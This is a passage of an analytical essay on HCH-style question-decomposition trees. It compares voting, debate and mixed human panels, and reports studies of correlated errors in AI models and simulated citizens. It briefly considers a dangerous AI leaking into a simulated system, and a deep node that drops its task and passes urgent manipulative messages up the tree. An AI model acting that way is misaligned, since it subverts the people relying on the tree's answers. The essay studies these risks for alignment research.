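0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 ≈ 0.79.

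Hugh would do better alone, or with two copies of himself. The newcomers correct some of his mistakes, but they more often overrule him when he is right. The group would improve on his 90 percent only if each newcomer were right more than 75 percent of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a larger group can overrule more individual errors, but less competent members lower its average competence. If the competence of successive newcomers falls toward one half quickly enough, the majority's accuracy can fall toward one half too. It's often hard to know who is less competent. Leaving out everyone without a university degree, for instance, might exclude some of the people who know most about the question.

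Averages are more forgiving than votes. Suppose Hugh's estimates are typically off by 10 minutes, and someone else's are off by 10*r* minutes. If neither tends to be too high or too low overall, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the two has a smaller expected squared error than Hugh's estimate as long as

(1 + *r*² + 2ρ*r*)/4 < 1, which means *r* < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ.

| Correlation with Hugh's errors | The other person helps if their typical error is below |
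|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 minutes |
| 0.5 | 13.0 minutes |
| 0 | 17.3 minutes |
| −0.5 | 23.0 minutes |

To improve the average, someone who thinks much like Hugh has to be nearly as accurate as he is, while someone whose errors are unrelated to his can be off by 73 percent more. The analysis in *When is a crowd wise?* likewise supports looking for members whose errors offset those of the rest. It also takes skill into account, because being different isn't enough if a member's errors are very large.

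For yes-or-no questions, much depends on how well the tree settles disagreements. Hugh again gets two of ten question types wrong. One candidate, Vera, gets only one type wrong, but it is one of Hugh's two. The other candidate, Sam, gets five types wrong and looks much worse on a general test, but he is right on both types that Hugh gets wrong.

Suppose the tree picks the right answer with probability *j* whenever the two disagree. With Vera, the tree is always wrong on the one type that she and Hugh both get wrong, and sometimes wrong on the one type where they disagree, so its error rate is 0.1 + 0.1(1 − *j*). Sam and Hugh never both get the same type wrong, but they disagree on seven types, so the error rate with Sam is 0.7(1 − *j*). If a coin flip settles disagreements, the tree is wrong 15 percent of the time with Vera and 35 percent with Sam. If the tree settles them correctly 90 percent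 of the time, the rates are 11 percent with Vera and 7 percent with Sam. Sam is the better choice only if *j* is above five sixths.

A copy of Hugh makes a poor judge between Hugh and Sam, because he will side with Hugh on the questions that made Sam worth adding. The tree needs another way to decide, such as a calculation that anyone can check or a photograph of the carpet. To find someone like Sam, whoever sets up the tree has to test the candidates on questions that Hugh is known to get wrong, because an overall score would have favored Vera.

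## Measured error correlation among AI models

Nobody can copy a person, so nobody knows how often two copies of one careful person would make the same mistake. AI models are the closest available test, because a model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and every run from the same file is an exact copy. Models would also have to stand in for Hugh in any HCH that someone could build.

Repeated answers from one model correspond to copies of Hugh. The answers can differ because the software chooses each word partly at random. A panel of models from different companies is more like a group of different people, although the models were trained on much the same text.

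### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had copies of one small model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

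Their system, MAKER, asked fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini for each move. Each copy received the rules, a winning strategy, the last move and the current position, and returned only the next move and the resulting position. The copies voted until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were wrong unusually often. It solved the puzzle without a mistake.

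If a copy is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability

*p<sup>k</sup>*/(*p<sup>k</sup>* + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in a thousand for short answers. At that rate, using one copy per move would produce about a thousand mistakes over roughly a million moves. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, a wrong move wins about one round of voting in a billion, so the whole solution fails about one time in a thousand. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

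The errors in this task are almost entirely noise. The prompt gave the copies a strategy, so the remaining errors were slips in following it. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. This is a small test. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so a modest overlap could easily go unnoticed. In the full solution, however, a few moves caused repeated errors for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

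Meyerson and colleagues state that their method succeeds only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. If even one of the million moves had violated this condition, the solution would probably have failed. They distinguish executing a given plan from the insight needed to find one, and mostly leave insight to future work. In the eye-surgery tree, adding up the price of glasses is execution, while deciding what to ask about the surgery requires insight.

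### When the most frequent answer is wrong

Voting helped the same GPT-4.1 mini less reliably on math problems. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), it answered each of 500 competition problems nine times. On 6.6 percent of them, it gave the right answer at least once but gave a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

The gap can be much larger for a weaker model. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed 256 answers from a very small Llama model to each of the same 500 problems. A single answer was right about 27 percent of the time. The right answer appeared at least once for 88 percent of the problems, but it was the most frequent answer for only 45 percent. Voting had practically reached that 45 percent limit by 64 answers.

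More than half of the answers were right on only 20 percent of the problems. The vote did better than this because, when a question has many possible answers, the most common one can win without a majority. If 30 percent of Hugh's copies give the right number and the other 70 percent give seventy different wrong ones, the right number wins easily. Accuracy below one half therefore makes the vote fail only when the errors concentrate on one answer. A prejudice is likely to concentrate them, but arithmetic slips may not.

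Bay and Yearick's data also support the assumption that copies' votes are independent once the question is fixed. Across all problems, the correlation between two answers' correctness was 0.40. But the model's success rate on any one problem hardly changed across five sessions, which implies a correlation of only about 0.0007 between answers to the same problem.

On hard questions, voting may hurt more often than it helps. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave two small models 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions and drew 64 answers per question. Compared with a single answer, a vote made the first model less accurate on 56.6 percent of the questions and the second on 65.7 percent. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for the first model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the second, because accuracy rose by as much as 70 points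 on a few questions.

Agreement among the copies didn't show when the winning answer could be trusted. On the questions where the copies agreed most, that answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for one model and 28.6 percent for the other, barely better than guessing.

Larger models can have the same problem. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a Gemini model answered questions about what a film scene implies. A vote among three runs scored 77.4, slightly below the 78.5 of one ordinary run. At least two of the three runs often misread the scene in the same way, for example by counting a person who appeared in two shots as two people.

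In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) found even less variation between copies. They collected 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on tasks such as checking a program or a mathematical solution. They assumed that each verdict depends on a hidden score and estimated the correlation between those scores. For repeated samples of one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three was hardly better than a single sample. These copies resemble the more consistent version of Hugh, whose tree gained less than one percentage point from unlimited votes.

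### Fewer errors, but more alike

AI models' errors seem to become more alike when the models reason more before answering, which bears on whether Hugh's copies would make more similar errors after a week of thought than after an hour. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used models that can answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning, with the same weights in both cases. This makes it possible to vary the amount of reasoning without changing the model.

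Althoubi tested two sizes of model on five sets of questions, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by 13 percentage points. For the larger model on competition mathematics, the chance of a match rose from 30 to 49 percent.

Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent. A vote among copies that reason therefore starts with more accurate answers but is less likely to correct the errors that remain. Hugh would probably still benefit from the extra time, but if his copies agreed on a wrong answer, their agreement would look more convincing after a week of thought than after an hour.

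### Letting the copies argue

Committee members can explain their answers and change their minds, which a vote among isolated copies doesn't allow. The usual version of this in AI research is multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often for two or three rounds.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. Across seven sets of questions, one copy of a small model averaged 72.1 percent accuracy alone, while five copies averaged at most 73.8 percent after a debate and 76.9 percent with a vote. On arithmetic problems, the vote was right 99 percent of the time. After five rounds of debate in which every copy saw all the others' answers, accuracy was 67 percent, less than one copy achieved alone.

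They explain this with a model in which each copy has some amount of support for every possible answer and increases its support for an answer whenever another copy gives it. If every copy is right with probability 0.6, then on average 60 percent of the answers a copy reads are right, so its own probability of being right stays at 0.6 on average, although a particular debate may raise or lower it. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

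This model counts answers and leaves out arguments. Debate should help if copies can recognize a good argument, and Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found some sign of that. In their debates, models changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But a vote among nine separate answers did just as well as three copies debating for three rounds, which took about the same number of answers. Over 23 models and four kinds of question, debate averaged 84.4 percent and the vote 84.8 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for one copy.

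In debates, teams of different models overturned 63.7 percent of the wrong majorities from the first round, while teams of copies overturned 42.9 percent. One would hope for the same advantage from people with different blind spots. Even so, debates among three different models were on average 1.04 points less accurate than a vote on nine separate answers from the same three models. Accuracy depended on how good the members were, not on how much they differed.

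Other comparisons give mixed teams similarly modest support. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates among different models occasionally beat the best team of copies, but usually scored between the best and worst teams of copies. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) let one model overrule another's majority vote. This could improve a weaker model's results, but the comparisons didn't show that it was better than using the more accurate model alone.

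### Giving the copies different personalities

Ferreira and colleagues also tried the easiest way to make copies differ, which is to give each one a persona. They wrote 50 unconventional personas, such as a Zen master who talks in riddles, and picked the most dissimilar ones for each model. Debates with personas were less accurate than debates without them on most tasks.

To find out whether the variety or the role-playing had caused the losses, they also tested teams with nearly identical personas. These teams did worst, losing 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 on common-sense questions. More varied teams lost less, so variety may have helped a little, but it didn't make up for the harm from role-playing. More varied personas also didn't lead to more disagreement in the first round of answers.

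This is discouraging for a tree that relies on copies of Hugh taking different perspectives, but the evidence is weak because the models were small and adopting a Zen master's style doesn't add any knowledge of carpets or leases. An instruction to remember what happened at past inspections might help more.

### Nine models, about two votes

A panel of models from different companies should make more varied errors than copies of one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

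The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "the tenant cleaned the carpet" implies that someone cleaned something, but not that the stain came out. A hundred people had already judged every pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

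9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent voters. With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates who voted independently on pairs of similar difficulty. Their majority was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine real models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

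Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. If the models had been independent judges, about 0.02 percent of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions:

| Task | Effective voters | Panel of nine | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
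|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Nobody could have picked the best single model without knowing the right answers, so the panel is still a reasonable choice for someone who has no record of the models' past accuracy. But giving the more accurate models more weight hardly helped. The stable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11 percent of the gap to the prediction for independent errors.

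Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping the pairs according to how much people disagreed about them, which misses pairs that are easy for people but misleading for models. A modest number of such pairs could produce the whole 22-point gap on the main set, even if the models' other errors were independent. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. Of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third of the set that people disagreed about most. Debatable answers can't be the full explanation, though, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent voters even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

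Using models from different companies reduced error correlation only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93 because the best models tended to fail on the same pairs.

Changing the prompt also made little difference. The effective number was 2.17 with a reworded question, 2.15 with the answer options in reverse order and 2.17 with more randomness in the answers. It fell to 1.94 when the models wrote out their reasoning first. All nine models got the same new prompt each time, so the experiment shows that the correlation doesn't depend on one particular wording, but it doesn't test what would happen if each model got a different one.

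### Are people less alike?

Kohli estimated that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, about twice as many as the models. This comparison is weak because of how Kohli made the estimate, but if it were right, it would strongly support using different people in a tree.

For each pair of sentences, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred that people had given. Each of the resulting ten "annotators" combines different people's answers to different pairs, so the estimate can't show how much the errors of any ten actual people overlap.

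The more serious problem is that the same hundred labels determine which answer is correct. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the right answer, and the few who read it properly are marked wrong. With two possible answers, at least half of the people are right on every question by definition, so the method can't count any question as misleading for people, though it can count many as misleading for models. It therefore hides the common biases that would make people's errors correlated.

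Careless labeling would also raise the human figure. A labeler who occasionally clicks at random makes errors that nobody else shares, which lowers the correlation without adding any insight.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. The comparison is flawed because the human range comes from separate work and some of the 0.77 must reflect outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. Even forecasters who knew each event's true probability would have perfectly correlated errors. If ten events each have a 10 percent chance and one of them happens, these forecasters would all say 10 percent for every event and be off by 90 percentage points on the one that happened.

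### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared wrong answers. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. In another collection, of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

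Random choice is a weak baseline because a good test includes wrong options that tempt nearly everyone. Two unrelated people might also choose the same wrong answer more than 33 percent of the time. The finding about accuracy is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that selecting models for capability may make their errors less varied. A panel of the nine most capable models may make fewer errors, but the models will have a larger proportion of those errors in common.

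Shared errors also affect how models grade each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. The effect was especially large for some models from the same company as the grader.

In Li and Hai's data, the hidden scores of models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. For models that are right 80 percent of the time, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between the errors themselves, which roughly agrees with Kohli's 0.39. If the hidden scores follow a bell curve, as Li and Hai assume, an unlimited panel of such models would be wrong 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single model. This is a better result than they found for copies.

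Newer models also make correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for the average model and 90.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

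At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group had the knowledge but couldn't use it. The figure is weak evidence for that, because with four options per question, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time. A few questions also referred to documents that the models didn't have, which caused some of the shared errors.

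### What carries over to copies of a person

The experiments with copies fit the theory well. The theory requires only that answers vary around a fixed tendency, so it should also hold for copies of Hugh who start in the same state.

The numbers are much less likely to apply to copies of Hugh. A software setting controls how random a model's answers are, and nobody can look up the equivalent setting for Hugh. His answers might vary more than those of a model that gives practically the same verdict every time, or less than those of a tiny model that gives dozens of answers to one math problem.

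The panels are also a poor guide to groups of people. Models from rival companies learn from overlapping text by similar methods, and none has first-hand experience of something like renting an apartment. A landlord and a tenant have different experiences as well as different opinions, so their errors may overlap less than those of Claude and Gemini. Good evidence for this would have to come from people answering questions whose answers are independently known.

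The evidence is more direct for an HCH that someone builds. If a model predicts what Hugh would say, every node has the model's errors in addition to Hugh's. Using models from nine companies might remove some of the model errors, but if their predictions were as correlated as Kohli's judgments, the nine would help only about as much as two independent models.

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any tested in these experiments. If the pattern that Kim and colleagues and Althoubi found continues, these models will make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they do make. Panels of them would then be right more often, but their errors would be harder to detect from disagreement among the members.

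## Putting different people in one tree: arrangements and costs

In an online discussion, a defender of HCH answered the complaint about monoculture by pointing out that the tree could simulate several people. An AI could learn to imitate a whole group, including its conversations, or it could imitate each person separately and let them communicate only through a rigid channel, such as forum posts. The defender's example of a group was everyone who works on the existential risks of AI.

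The defender would not go as far as including the whole world, because a dangerous AI would probably leak into the system. Presumably a faithful simulation of everyone would include whoever builds such an AI, and the AI's output could then reach the tree's answers. In a later note, the defender considered this leak a bigger problem than they had assumed in the original reply.

So a mixed tree would probably contain a modest number of chosen people. There are at least four ways to arrange them:

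- Put a different person at each node.
- Put several people at every node and let them vote.
- Give each person a separate tree and let the trees vote at the end.
- Let one person's tree produce an answer and have other people review it.

### Ten parts that all have to be right

Suppose a question splits into ten parts that must all be answered correctly, everyone is wrong on 10 percent of such parts, and different people's mistakes are unrelated. The outcome then depends on how each person's own mistakes are distributed.

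At one extreme, a person's mistakes all have the same cause, such as a prejudice that affects some questions and not others. Hugh then gets either all ten parts right or all ten wrong. At the other extreme, his mistakes on different parts are independent. The table shows how often all ten parts are right in each case. In the middle column, each person has a 5 percent chance of getting everything wrong and otherwise gets each part wrong about 5.3 percent of the time.

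| Arrangement | People | All right or all wrong | Some of each | Separate mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's tree | 1 | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| A different person at each node | 10 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Three new people at every node | 30 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The same three people at every node | 3 | 97% | 84% | 75% |
| Three separate trees with a final vote | 3 | 97% | 58% | 28% |

Ten unrelated people are all correct with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. A majority of three unrelated voters is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so ten such votes are all correct with probability 0.972¹⁰, or 75 percent. If each person is either right about everything or wrong about everything, a final vote among three trees is equivalent to one vote among three people, and it is correct 97 percent of the time. If each person's mistakes are independent, each tree is correct only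 35 percent of the time. A majority of the three is then correct with probability 3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³, or about 28 percent, which is worse than one tree.

Giving every node to a different person, the most obvious way to add diversity to the tree, is never better than using Hugh at every node. It exposes the answer to ten people's mistakes without giving anyone the chance to correct them.

Three separate trees do much better than thirty people voting at the nodes when most errors have a shared cause, but much worse when errors are mostly independent. The two arrangements do about equally well when the shared cause accounts for seven of the ten percentage points of error. A designer who doesn't know the proportion should therefore lean toward voting at the nodes.

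Having the same three people vote at every node looks better still. It can't do worse than a final vote among their separate trees, at least if they would give the same answers either way. Whenever two of the three trees contain no mistakes, those two people also outvote the third at every node. Voting at each node can also produce the right answer when each person makes one mistake, each at a different node.

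But all three have to answer the same list of sub-questions, and somebody has to write it. If Hugh writes it and forgets to ask how old the carpet was, the others won't vote on the carpet's age. Suppose that whoever writes a list leaves out something vital one time in ten. In the all-or-nothing case, the 97 percent falls to 87 for three people who share a list, but only to 91 for three trees whose owners each write their own. Separate trees protect against a badly divided question, which voting on the parts can't fix.

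Using different people is worthwhile only if the mistakes come from Hugh's misconceptions, since three copies of Hugh at every node correct accidental mistakes just as well.

### Letting others review the answer

Reviewing takes the least work of the four arrangements, because the reviewers don't have to build a tree. Suppose a reviewer whose judgment is unrelated to Hugh's accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. In the all-or-nothing case, Hugh's tree gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones in every hundred. The reviewer accepts 81 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones, so accepted answers are right about 98 percent of the time.

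Nine of the other 17 answers were right. Running the tree again on those 17 questions won't help, because Hugh's prejudice will produce the same result, so somebody else has to answer them. But when mistakes are accidental, another run gives the tree a new chance to answer correctly. If Hugh's tree keeps trying until the reviewer accepts, its success rate rises from 35 to 71 percent, and it takes a little over two runs on average.

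A reviewer with a different background may also notice a question that nobody in the tree asked, such as how old the carpet is. That makes review a natural first step for anyone who wants Hugh's considered judgment but doesn't quite trust it. But Hugh still determines the content, because reviewers can reject his answer but can't replace it with their own.

### The price of working with strangers

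All these figures assume that people understand one another, which is easier for copies of Hugh than for strangers. Any copy would understand a note that reads "same problem as the flat on Elm Street", while a stranger needs the whole story and may still misunderstand it. A ten-node tree sends nine questions down and nine answers up. If strangers misread one message in fifty, all eighteen are understood correctly only 70 percent of the time.

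Copies may also trust one another more, though critics and defenders of HCH have argued about how much this is worth. Many economists trace the waste in large organizations to people wanting different things, so that they hide information, claim credit and bargain for their own benefit. A tree of copies with a single goal might avoid this waste, but a mixed tree would bring it back.

One critic replied that startups of about twenty people have plenty of coordination problems even though everyone seems to be on the same side. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic whose residents spent hours every week negotiating what each of them was allowed to do. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiating stopped. The residents had always trusted one another to be honest about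 their exposure, but they had no easy way to tell how much a walk or a takeout meal mattered to someone else.

This seems right but incomplete. It means that copies have organizational problems too, but strangers have the same problems as well as conflicting aims. The same critic suspected that most people expect an organization staffed by copies of themselves to work unusually well, and that most of them are wrong.

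If an AI has to predict the members, ten templates require interviews and test answers from ten people. With a fixed budget for these, the AI has less data on each person than it would have had on Hugh, so it makes more errors in predicting them.

### More people to persuade

A bad argument is more likely to fool someone in a mixed tree. Say one person in ten would fall for it. With copies of Hugh, there's a 10 percent chance that it fools all of them, and otherwise it fools none. If ten different people read it, there's a 65 percent chance that it fools at least one. If one captured node can ruin the answer, the mixed tree is much easier to attack.

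The reverse is true if several people have to pass the argument up the tree. Critics of HCH have worried about a node deep in the tree that drops its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If one person in ten would pass such a message on, it has a one in ten chance of getting past four copies of Hugh, but only a one in 10,000 chance of getting past four different people.

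It therefore matters whether different people are at the same level of the tree or at successive levels. Putting different people at successive levels guards against contagious messages, though each added person can also make mistakes.

### Whoever sits at the top

Adding different people lower down leaves Hugh in charge of the top node. In one respect, a mixed tree gives him more power. He can't get a more favorable opinion by choosing among his own copies, since they all have the same sympathies. With ten different people to consult, he can send the question about the stain to the one who also owns apartments. He may do this honestly, because he thinks that person knows the most about carpets.

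Assigning each question to a person at random would stop Hugh from choosing his advisers, but it would also stop him from sending a legal question to a lawyer. A group could share the top node, or each member could have a separate tree, so that no one person's choice of questions decides the result. Each of these fixes moves the result further from Hugh's own enlightened judgment, which HCH was supposed to define.

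Putting different people in one tree also raises the question of who picks the group. A research community selects its own members, partly for thinking alike, so they may share biases that outsiders would notice. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes a method for aligning a language model with public input, stresses stating explicitly which public is meant and calls for a process that doesn't give one party an arbitrary advantage. Both requirements are sensible, but somebody still has to decide who counts as the public in a given dispute, such as one about a carpet.

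### Disagreements about facts and about values

When people disagree about a fact, such as what the carpet was worth before the stain, averaging their answers can remove error. Suppose instead that Hugh thinks the tenant should have to prove the stain was old, and the tenant thinks the landlord should have to prove it was new. Splitting the difference may be a fair compromise between people with different values, but calling it more accurate than either view assumes that there is a right answer and that it probably lies somewhere in the middle.

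Compromises also behave strangely in trees. Say the tenant owes money only if tenants should pay for accidents and should also pay for carpets that were due for replacement anyway. Three people have firm views:

| | Pay for accidents? | Pay for worn-out carpets? | Does this tenant owe money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
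| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three vote at each node, the tenant has to pay, because both sub-questions get a yes. If they each run a tree and vote at the end, the tenant pays nothing. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Nobody made a mistake, so error rates can't settle which arrangement is better. The tenant could reasonably complain about paying when two of the three thought nothing was owed.

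Three competent people may be plenty for questions of fact, but a small panel can easily misrepresent the values of the people it stands for. If 40 percent of a population sides with landlords, a random panel of three will have a majority that sides with landlords 35 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for a panel of 101.

It would help to settle the facts first and vote only on the rest. One way would be to show everybody the same evidence and treat any remaining disagreement as a matter of values. But Hugh's prejudice also affects whose testimony he believes, so the prejudice would then count as one of his values and be given weight in the compromise.

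### Simulating a public

The expense of large panels was the starting point for *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike 2023), by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. Leike noted that technology companies mostly decided by themselves how their AI systems should handle contested questions. An alternative is the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. But a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run, and an AI system faces millions of such questions.

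Leike therefore proposed to simulate them:

1. Collect questions on which reasonable people with the same information disagree, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to help them with the facts, and record everything.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, convictions and formative experiences.
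4. For a new question, let copies of the model deliberate with a different background for each copy, and combine their conclusions.

He imagined a button next to each ChatGPT answer that would let a user contest it and start a simulated debate. Anyone could read the debate or join in. He didn't want these debates to replace real people's decisions on important matters.

The last step leaves open how to combine the conclusions. The simulated people could talk until they reach a compromise, though one may not exist. They could hold an ordinary vote, which tends to ignore minorities with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, where people can cast extra votes on what they care about most, but each extra vote on an issue uses more credits than the last. The software could stop simulated voters from trading these votes, which is hard to do in real life. Leike also suggested rerunning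 each debate with different participants to see how much the result depends on who takes part.

Leike acknowledged several drawbacks. The few people whose debates train the model would have far more influence than anyone else. The model might rely on stereotypes, and if a decision went wrong, there would be no person to hold responsible. Education also tends to change people's values, so making the simulated people wiser might make them less like those they represent. He saw the proposal as a practical step toward CEV, but it would leave moral progress to real people, with new recordings whenever their views changed.

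Viewed as a deliberating tree, Leike's public has many templates but only one predictor, so every member shares that predictor's errors. The same is true of *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, a proposal written for OpenAI's call for ideas on steering AI democratically. Each voter drafts a set of principles for AI. A GPT model then simulates a debate between two drafts and merges them into one that both sides should accept, repeating this until a single draft is left.

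That is a tree with different people at the bottom and copies of one model everywhere else. With 1,024 voters, each idea goes through ten merges. If the model keeps an unusual idea in 80 percent of merges, about 11 percent of such ideas reach the end. In the proposal's first trial, the model did little more than combine the two lists, which loses no ideas.

### Whether simulated people stay different

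A simulated public helps against shared errors only if its members keep the differences between the people they represent. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether six AI models keep these differences. They gave the models 640 invented Korean personas, varied by sex, age, education and region, and asked eight two-option policy questions from national surveys, such as whether to put the environment or economic growth first.

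With GPT-6-sol, the main model, the personas' answers were far too uniform. Nearly all of them preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. The personas missed the survey results by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. They also often got wrong which of two groups favored an option more. In 110 such comparisons, they matched the survey 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties.

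Personas within each group were much more alike than real people were. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaire, which had longer lists of options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 percent of the time. Two real people who matched on all four traits did so 4 to 8 percent of the time.

The average error over the eight questions was 41 points with no persona and 30 with the four demographic facts. A full life story did not lower it further, with an average error of 31 points.

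The personas then deliberated in groups of six, with three on each side. Over three rounds, 35 to 50 percent of them changed their minds, and the transcripts read like a real exchange of reasons. But Jang and colleagues also ran a version where each persona saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, these isolated personas ended up with nearly the same split of opinion as those that had talked to each other. On most questions, it made little difference whether a group started unanimous for either side or evenly divided.

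The most likely explanation is that the personas drifted toward what the model itself tends to favor. Jang and colleagues mention that Taubenfeld and colleagues had already found such a drift in simulated partisans in 2024. If the personas did drift this way, the 640 citizens are closer to 640 copies of the model with different names.

Jang and colleagues made a tougher comparison, with a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panelists who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after they studied the materials and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from records of the first survey. Initial support among them ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, a majority favored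 stopping under all six models, whereas the real panel recommended resuming.

This isn't a full test of Leike's proposal. The models had not been trained on recorded deliberations and ran with their reasoning modes off. The life stories belonged to invented people, and the reactor records held only age, sex, province, occupation and party. Leike had warned that demographic facts are a poor guide to anyone's views and wanted participants to describe themselves. A model trained on what real people wrote and said might do much better, but for now the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a simulated panel is diverse.

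Jang and colleagues gave each simulated citizen an argument against its current position and varied only the label describing the argument's source. In every model, fewer citizens switched sides when the label attributed the argument to another participant than when it had no source. When the label presented it as the citizen's own previous contribution, 81 to 93 percent switched. Copies in an HCH tree may be just as easy to sway if they know that a message comes from a copy. Human copies might be more careful, but a tree built from AI predictions could have this weakness, and varying the labels might help as much as using different people.

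Another way to keep the differences is to base each agent on a different real person. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where each AI agent starts from one person's views and deliberates for that person. Ideally, people would read what their agents had argued and correct them, which nobody can do for an invented persona. This checking would take up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

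Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use for simulated debates: collecting arguments for people to read. Their personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. Hugh could use such a list to find questions he hadn't thought of, without caring how many simulated tenants agreed. The surveys record people's opinions but not their reasons, so we don't know whether the list would contain what real tenants have to say.
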